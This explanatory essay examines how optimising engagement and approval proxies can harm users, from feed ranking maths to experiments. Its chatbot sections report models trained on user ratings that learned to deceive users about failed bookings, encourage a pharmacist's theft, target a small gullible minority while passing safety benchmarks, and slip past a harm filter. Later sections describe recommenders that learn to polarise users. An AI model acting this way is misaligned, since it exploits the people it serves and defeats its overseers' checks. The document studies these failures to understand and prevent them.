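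Selecting harder for engagement can be counterproductive when the discrepancy between engagement and benefit has heavier tails. Suppose a platform has 1,000 clips whose benefit ranges evenly from 0 to 10. For 990 of them, the engagement score equals the benefit. The other ten, scattered at random across that range, have some quality that makes people stare, which adds 100 to their engagement score. If the platform keeps the top 100 clips by engagement, it gets those ten plus the 90 best of the rest, and the average benefit is about 9.1. If it keeps only the top ten, it gets only the clips that make people stare, and the average benefit is 5, the same as if it had chosen clips at random.

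El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a general version of this for power laws, distributions in which enormous values are uncommon but not negligible. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, goal and proxy become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. They also give a rough limit on how selective an optimiser should be when the discrepancy has a thick tail. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's system picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, roughly the top 1%. No engagement metric is likely to track benefit to the user that closely, so if the discrepancy in a feed has a thick tail, feeds are already much more selective than the limit allows.

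In the example of the 1,000 clips, selection could do no worse than choosing at random, because a clip's pull was unrelated to its benefit. Selection can do worse if the least beneficial items have the strongest pull. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which benefit can't fall below zero and items with little benefit tend to have very large discrepancies. As selection becomes stricter, expected benefit falls towards zero. In one version, once the lowest accepted score is high enough, each doubling of it cuts expected benefit to about a quarter of its previous value. A somewhat lighter tail makes the fall steeper, because in this construction an item must then have even less benefit to reach the same extreme discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if harm can be arbitrarily large and the most harmful options have the thickest tail, the expected loss has no limit either, even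 when the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal.

### What a platform would have to measure

These results all assume particular distributions. To know which one describes a feed, a company would need an estimate of benefit that doesn't come from engagement. It could, for example, ask people the next day whether a video was worth their time. It would have to ask about videos at every level of predicted engagement and sample heavily from the top, where the cases differ most. A random survey of 100 of the 1,000 clips would include, on average, only one of the ten that make people stare. The company could then plot average benefit against engagement to see whether it keeps rising, levels off or turns down.

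The company can't settle this with engagement data alone, because the data doesn't separate benefit from discrepancy. It needs to know how quickly large values become rarer for benefit and for discrepancy separately, and whether the largest discrepancies occur alongside low benefit. The survey answers would also be a proxy, with their own discrepancy. The results would go out of date whenever the company changed the ranking or people changed how they used it.

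Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that recommender systems produce them, because recommendations change users' preferences, which then influence later recommendations. In a very simple simulation of this loop, they found that optimisation eventually harmed the goal. They conclude that testing an algorithm on a fixed dataset isn't enough, because the dataset can't include changes that the algorithm will cause. However, nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day, so real watch times have an upper limit that the mathematical distributions lack. The practical question is therefore whether benefit starts to fall within the range that a platform can reach.

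Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default, because the favourable ones require narrow conditions, and that nobody can know in advance the point at which harm begins. They want to limit the optimisation of general-purpose AI because they fear an irreversible loss of control. The argument is weaker for feeds. Not knowing which distribution applies is no evidence that it is the harmful one, and a company can restore last month's ranking. But it is hard to know when to do so, since the metric may not show the harm, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

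### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

The tail results are about choosing from a set of options. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a different problem, in which the optimiser uses limited resources to change the state of the world. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth reproduces their central proof and examines what follows from it.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as how entertained, how rested and how well informed a person is. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and raising any feature uses more of a fixed supply of resources. True utility, the model's name for the goal, may depend on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each one it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every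 feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. If the proxy were at its maximum while some neglected feature, say rest, was still above its minimum, then lowering rest slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free a little of the budget. Using that on entertainment, which the proxy includes, would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its maximum. The same argument applies to every neglected feature, however valuable, so maximising the proxy pushes them all to their minimum.

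The theorem covers only the end point, not how fast the neglected features fall or whether they fall at all early on. It also doesn't show that anyone is worse off, because the gains in the measured features might outweigh the losses.

Neth uses an example with two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the last. The goal is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but x could equally be entertainment and y rest. The best affordable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a person starts at (3, 3), and the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it takes anything from y:

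| x (the proxy) | y | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, raising the proxy brings the goal close to its best possible value. After that, each step gives up more y for a smaller gain in x. The final step increases x by 0.08 and reduces y by one unit. By the end, the goal has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern of improvement followed by decline in a more complicated example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in 2023 when they used reinforcement learning to optimise against a simplified reward model, a learned stand-in for the judgement that training is supposed to satisfy.

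For a person who starts at (2, 2), optimising x still ends at (4.25, 0), but the goal rises from 4 to 4.25. Even the most extreme optimisation of the proxy leaves this person slightly better off than doing nothing, although the goal would have been higher at an intermediate point such as (4, 2), where it is 6.

### When the losses outweigh the gains

To turn their theorem into a prediction of harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that fit the budget and reach at least that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lower limits. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without breaking the budget or dropping below the chosen level. They proved that optimising any proxy can push true utility down to any level if and only if Compactness holds, provided that some neglected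 feature can fall far enough.

Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the two-feature example even though the person who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, since the lower limit on y stops it from falling further. If y could fall to −5, the same optimisation would leave the goal at about −0.7, but the theorem doesn't establish that real features have such low limits.

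Compactness is too strong because it excludes every measure of utility that has a worst possible value. We can rescale the goal in the example to run between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. The person who starts at (3, 3) loses out exactly as before, but Compactness no longer holds. A condition meant to identify harmful optimisation shouldn't depend on the choice of scale, and optimisation can do harm even when things can't get infinitely bad.

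Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state that maximises true utility has at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Since optimising the proxy drives all neglected features to their minimum, it then can't maximise true utility. Actual Balance holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now.

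| Start | Goal at the start | Goal with the proxy at its maximum | Best possible goal | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | holds | holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | holds | fails |

Rescaling doesn't affect whether either condition holds. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance only which states are better than others. This makes them easier to apply to something like a person's wellbeing, for which nobody has a precise unit.

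Minimal Balance is hard to dispute if the neglected features matter at all. The argument depends more on Actual Balance, which is easier to doubt. Neth defends it by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so completely removing something valuable would make it worse. That is plausible for someone who sleeps well and has friends, but less so for someone who has little to lose. Actual Balance also contains most of the conclusion. Anyone who accepts that a life without rest, however entertaining, is worse than the present one needs the theorem only to show that optimising entertainment leads to losing rest.

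### Changing the proxy or stopping early

The gap between the highest possible value of the goal and the value reached through the proxy is a rough estimate of what better measurement is worth. In the two-feature example, it is about 2.4. Neth notes that it would be better to find out and pursue what people really value if the burden of doing so were smaller than this gap. Often nobody can do this, so the practical question is how to use a flawed proxy safely.

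Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested changing the proxy during optimisation. At each stage it would include the features that currently add most and least to true utility for the resources they use, while the optimiser holds the other features constant. Resources then move from where they do least good to where they do most, and if Compactness holds, the process reaches the best state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and that someone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. Optimising several proxies together can help, but they may all omit the same thing, as likes, shares and watch time all omit sleep.

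Stopping early is less demanding because one needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. One optimises the best proxy available, stops when true utility starts to fall, looks for a better proxy and begins again. In the example that starts at (3, 3), this means stopping at x = 3.58, where the goal is 6.58, close to its maximum. This method does not guarantee reaching the best state.

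Even that can be hard to find out. The effects may be slow to appear, and as Neth points out, something else may have caused them. If a company learned that its users were sleeping worse, it would have to find out whether the feed was responsible. A/B tests are well suited to this, since outside events affect both groups alike, but a seven-day test will miss harm that takes months to develop. The company must also want to stop. At x = 3.58 the proxy can still rise by 0.67, and if advertising revenue depends on the proxy, stopping there costs money.

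### Pressure towards failure, and what holds it in check

John and colleagues treat all such cases as one phenomenon, proxy failure, which occurs in governments, companies, brains and animals. They use the term for any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for every rat tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents began farming rats.

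John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when two conditions hold. Rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. A feed meets both conditions, because the platform promotes videos according to clicks or time spent, and there are many ways to get a click. Social media is among their examples, with entertainment as a possible goal and videos as the things that compete. If a platform tries enough videos and keeps those with the highest watch time, it will find some that gain watch time without serving the goal as well, even if no creator is trying to game the system.

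But they stress that pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that it is hard to raise one without the other. Others lose some accuracy but remain useful. When a proxy diverges too far from the goal, the scheme may collapse, as the Hanoi bounty did. Companies also face a check from the market, because a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things loses money and has to change its targets or go out of business.

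The market check protects users only where harming them is bad for profit, and on a platform funded by advertising it may not be. John and colleagues acknowledge that a failure at one level can serve a goal at another, as when a firm profits from food that disrupts the signals the brain uses to judge nutrition.

Their account is better at organising examples than at predicting outcomes. They acknowledge that no one has rigorously tested the claim that complexity makes failure more likely, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole process would look like. The account gives good reason to expect pressure on engagement metrics, but no way to calculate how far those metrics will diverge from what users want.

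### Limited attention and the option to quit

Neither Neth nor John and colleagues work out what their conditions imply for engagement, so what follows is an inference from their arguments.

Attention has a limited budget like the theorem's, because a day has only 24 hours. An hour spent on a feed is not available for sleep, work or friends, none of which the feed's metrics include. A platform that optimises session length therefore faces the kind of trade-off that the theorem requires. At first it may fill unused time, like the spare budget at (3, 3), but further growth has to take time from something else. The theorem applies less strongly to likes, which take a second to give, so a platform could collect many more of them without taking time from the rest of a person's day.

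Taken literally, the theorem implies that the most engaging possible app would reduce its users' sleep and friendships to the lowest possible levels. This doesn't generally happen, because users decide whether to look at what the company puts on the screen. Most people would delete an app long before they stopped sleeping. Their ability to quit works like the lower limit on y in the example, because it stops the neglected features from falling as far as they otherwise could.

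This limits how much users can lose, but the loss may still be large. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with good foresight leaves only when the app is no longer better than nothing. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. Such a user is no worse off than before they had the app, so the condition fails, as it does at (2, 2). But they may have lost a great deal compared with an earlier, better version of the app, as at (3, 3). So people can be right to argue that an app must be good for its users because they keep coming back, while others are right to complain that it has got much worse.

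A user whose friends are all on the same app will put up with more before leaving, because leaving also means losing touch with them. Being able to leave also offers little protection against losses that the user doesn't trace to the app. A person who has slept badly for months may blame work and keep scrolling.

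## How systems find weaknesses that nobody specified

The models so far assume that some content raises engagement without benefiting anyone, and that optimisation will find it. A company can find such content without psychologists or bad intentions, using only records of what people did, a program that predicts what they will do next, and a rule for keeping whatever raises the metric.

### Weaknesses as patterns in data

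The program needs very little information about people. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a widely used design in which the model assigns every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. To predict how much a user will engage with an item, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit past behaviour, and nobody decides what each number stands for. Newer systems use neural networks to produce the lists but match users to items in much the same way.

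Suppose a model uses only two numbers. The first happens to track an interest in cooking and the second an interest in people winning at slot machines.

| User | Cooking video (0.9, 0.1) | Slot-machine win (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Keen cook (0.9, 0) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Recovering gambler (0.2, 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.83 |

The gambler gets the slot-machine clip, perhaps because he lingered on similar clips before or because people with similar histories did. The model has no rule that targets gamblers and nothing that represents addiction. It would have handled a love of opera in the same way.

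A/B tests extend the search to things the predictor doesn't control, such as autoplay and the timing of notifications.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as predicting clicks while hoping to identify preferences. How much people's clicks differ from their preferences depends partly on how they were behaving when the system recorded the clicks.

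### What hurried choices teach an algorithm

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that snap decisions teach an algorithm prejudices that its users would reject on reflection. In their model, the probability that someone engages with an item rises with

u × (1 − b)

where u is how much the person values the item. The bias b is zero for items from the person's own group and positive for items from other groups, and it is larger when people choose quickly. The algorithm sees only the choices, so it treats the effect of b as part of what the user wants.

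To test this, the researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name signalled race and gender. The researchers also randomly gave participants either five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, or fifteen minutes, which they told them was plenty. Participants with fifteen minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while those with five minutes were 3.1 points more likely.

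The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, and the second about one position higher.

Ranking can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose people choose own-group films 18.5% of the time and otherwise identical films 18% of the time. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in the choices, but an algorithm that ranks films by how likely people are to choose them would put every own-group film above its otherwise identical counterpart.

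A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The own-group gap was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 among unhurried ones, and neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still ranked own-group films higher, by 3.3 positions after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms can magnify a bias too small to detect in the choices. But an algorithm can also magnify chance differences, and in this experiment haste didn't make the choices more biased. Their audits of Facebook fit the theory better. They found bias in the News Feed, where people act quickly, but detected none in friend suggestions, where people take more care.

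If people are also more impulsive about food, gambling or arguments when they scroll quickly, a model trained on their scrolling will learn those impulses as well as their prejudices.

### A chatbot trained on approval

A chatbot has far more ways to win a response than a feed does, because it writes its own replies instead of choosing from existing posts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' approval. They focused on gameable feedback, meaning approval that a system can win by harming or deceiving the person who gives it.

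They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In most settings, a separate copy of the same model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In the action-advice setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations with simulated users.
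2. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate examples of good and bad replies and no direct comparisons between them.
4. The updated chatbot started the next round.

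The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. It could find a better-rated reply only by producing one at random, and its safety training made the replies that would score highest less likely. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
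|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user confides a problem such as drinking or gambling | Support for what the user wants to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance: a booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking succeeded, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Action-advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead, because the simulated user then has a good experience | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
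| Political-questions: a user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

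Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Replacing KTO with a simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not match the process that produces a reply, so this evidence can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. The training didn't require such an intention, because it reinforced highly rated replies regardless of how the chatbot produced them.

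### Singling out 2% of users

In those runs, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. That is plausible for failed bookings, since users cannot see the error, but many people who talk to a therapist want honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy-talk with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. The chatbot received background notes that described the minority as gullible or overdependent on it.

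Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 9. Training for high ratings would then favour encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else good advice.

| Policy | Average rating |
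|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone good advice | 8.88 |
| Encourage only the gameable 2% | 9.00 |

Giving everyone good advice already scores close to the maximum, and the last 0.12 comes entirely from harming the 2%. A company that looked at average satisfaction would see a small improvement.

Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The researchers ran public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than before training. The chatbot that singled out 2% of users scored about the same as before.

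The experiment had told the chatbot which users were gullible, so the researchers tested whether it needed that information in further runs where half the users were gameable. In one run, the background notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because that word had made it behave more cautiously.

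In another run, the two groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest. The chatbot needs some cue that correlates with gameable feedback, but the cue can be arbitrary or can emerge during the conversation. Favourite colour predicted gullibility perfectly in the simulation, but it would not do so among real users, and how reliable other cues would be is unknown.

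### What safety data and filters did

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training, to give the chatbot examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

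They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

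In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is harder to recognise as deception. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that had passed. The filter became another proxy, because training favoured whatever scored well with users without triggering it.

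### How far the result carries over

The experiments show that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it will. Language models supplied all the ratings. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice scenario the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both features are unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism in a lower-stakes setting.

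The closest replication had mixed results. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, all except bookings. Half the simulated users in each setting were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than the others.

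Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72). Further tests traced this reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the chatbot played a therapist and whether the prompt stated the user's vulnerability or left the model to infer it from the wording.

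In one action-advice example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot praised the idea and told her to do it. When a new parent who sounded more cautious asked about smoking to relieve stress, the chatbot suggested ways to relax without it.

The therapy-talk result shows that a system won't necessarily exploit a weakness, even when doing so is rewarded. The simulated users also rewarded warmth and personal attention, so a reply could get a high rating without encouraging the harmful plan. The larger models mostly produced such replies. If serving users is rewarded about as highly as exploiting them, a more capable system may do less harm.

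The training method probably also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared only five replies to the same prompt, which favours behaviour the model already produces fairly often and leaves more of its original safety training in place. Both sets of experiments used simulated users and models much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the size trend may not continue in larger models.

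### Creators search on the same metric

Outside creators make most of what platforms rank. They see which posts do well and produce more like them, so they too are searching for whatever scores well on the platform's metric. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an adversarial failure. A ranking rule may be harmless for the posts a platform already has and still lead creators to make worse ones.

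Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators. Each creator decides how much to spend on quality and how much on tricks, such as a sensational headline. In their simplest example,

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

benefit to the user = quality − tricks / t + α

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. It is always below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the benefit of a post that took no effort. Users refuse any post that would leave them worse off than no post at all. Among the posts a user would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement score.

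Suppose tricks are free (γ = 0) and both t and α equal 1.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure clickbait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good post with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Good post without clickbait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The third post wins the ranking. Creators add clickbait until the user is about to refuse, and after that they can add more only by improving the quality. Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, and the user gets nothing from either. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would have no reason to make an effort, but the user would get a benefit of 1.

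Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever all users are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can serve them better. When users vary enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Creators who chase engagement each aim at a narrow group of users, so they gain little from investing in quality.

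The model also counts against the obvious remedy of making tricks harder. If users are alike, this lowers the average quality of what they consume, because creators then divert effort from quality to tricks. This suggests that publishing a ranking formula, as X does, could raise quality by making the formula easier to game. But users don't necessarily benefit, because when tricks take no effort, quality is at its highest and the tricks cancel out all of its value.

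The real-world evidence for this pattern is thin. Using Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users, Immorlica and her co-authors found that tweets readers judged angrier also had more likes. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The researchers treat likes as a sign of quality and anger as a trick to gain engagement. But if anger itself attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angrier tweets were no better.

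Language models can now do this search for creators. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

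With the second method, the social media results were:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the original model | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Qwen's disinformation rose by 188.6%, almost tripling, but stayed below 5% of posts. In one case, the original article reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular, so gaining popularity didn't always require more disinformation. Across all three tasks, El and Zou found that misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm they measured.

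In the only test with real people, which concerned sales, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on humans, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su et al., 2026) followed adaptation over a longer period. It simulated publishers who want a language model to rank their documents highly, since highly ranked documents are more likely to appear as sources in its answers. The metric is a machine's ranking instead of human engagement, but the publishers face the same incentive.

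In each round, the program identified the five measurable features, such as length or the number of headings, that best distinguished the top 10% of documents from the rest. Another model then rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to look more like the top 10%. After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the top 10% and its quality, as judged by a third model, had fallen in all six subject areas. The average fall was 0.068, ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages.

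In three areas, the researchers also ran a control in which documents moved towards randomly chosen features. The correlation barely changed for retail and debate. For news, it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 when publishers copied the winners. Copying the winners therefore damaged the signal more than rewriting alone.

The documents mostly kept their quality, and in retail they improved. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms, this looks more like the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which the measure gets worse but the goal doesn't suffer. However, the simulated publishers, unlike real ones, had instructions to preserve factual claims, and an audit found invented information in only 3.4% of their rewrites.

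### Changing users to make them easier to satisfy

The systems and creators discussed so far exploit people as they are. An optimiser could also change people so that they respond more readily later. This danger is greatest when training rewards long-term results.

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of balanced news items and 50% of partisan ones. After seeing three partisan items, the user becomes more partisan and clicks on 80% of later ones. The expected number of clicks is:

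| Items shown | Balanced only | Partisan only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

A system that predicts only the next click will show balanced news if users click on it 60% of the time and on partisan news 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning over ten items also credits early partisan items with the clicks that come later. It can therefore learn to show partisan items that get fewer clicks at first but lead the user to click more afterwards.

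One-step prediction can also change people, but only as a side effect. If the user had started out clicking on 65% of partisan items, a one-step system would have shown them, and the user would have become more partisan. But the system's objective doesn't reward giving up clicks to cause that change.

David Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this incentive can appear in systems that seem to lack it. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users. They found that a learner trained on immediate results may not exploit this effect, but that an outer process that adjusts the learner according to its later performance can train it to do so. A long A/B test could act as such a process. If a company keeps the ranking algorithm whose users click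 most in the eighth week, it may select one that has changed those users, even if the algorithm predicts only the next click.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call the deliberate version "user tampering". In their simulation, a reinforcement-learning recommender learned to polarise users with its early political recommendations, because polarised users were easier to please later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check for this before release. They trained a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then penalised recommenders that moved preferences outside a range considered safe. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while keeping users engaged. Someone still has to decide which changes are safe, and people's tastes also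 change for good reasons.

These results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how people's preferences respond to content. The evidence from chatbots is even weaker. When Williams and colleagues rewarded conversations over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't rise significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they haven't shown this experimentally.

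Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2022 paper on preference shifts, made a stronger claim about existing feeds in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that algorithms that maximise clicks learn to change people's preferences to make them more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, he argued, so the algorithms push users towards extremes.

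The incentive he describes is real for a system that optimises over a long period, but most feeds don't appear to do this. De Pasquale and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and companies haven't widely deployed them. One obstacle is that learning from real people is difficult. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains its recommender on simulated responses because real feedback is slow and risky to collect, and because showing someone one item changes how they respond to the next. This obstacle will shrink as simulators improve.

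Retraining and repeated A/B tests can favour changes in users without any explicit long-term planning, so Russell's claim could still hold. But direct evidence of this in a deployed feed is lacking. Researchers would have to show that a feed shows items that get less engagement now but make its users more predictable later. Finding that users have become more extreme wouldn't be enough, because one-step prediction, creators' adaptation and the users' own choices could each produce the same trend.

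## How much social media use comes from habit and poor self-control

Kleinberg and colleagues' model explains how a feed could keep people longer than they want to stay, but it includes no data on how often this happens. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated from a field experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of the time their participants spent on social media.

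These economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A habit forms when using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow. People have a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment in a June policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, and still estimated that about a third of social media use comes from habit and poor self-control.

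### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which did not reveal that the study was about phones or social media. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard. Every five seconds, it recorded which app was open on the screen, but not what they were viewing in it. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. It focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting and used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

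The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to use these apps less. They paid $50 for each hour a participant cut from their daily average over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 per hour of use avoided. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it started, and Phone Dashboard kept recording for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
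|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the payments | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payments | 56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

Part of the reduction in use lasted after the payments stopped, which is the evidence for habit formation. If the payments had only restrained people temporarily, use should have returned to normal.

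A separate random draw gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, so people were always deciding for their future selves. When they reached a limit, the app closed. Some participants could extend their time at once, others only after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others not at all. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, but setting them was optional and unpaid.

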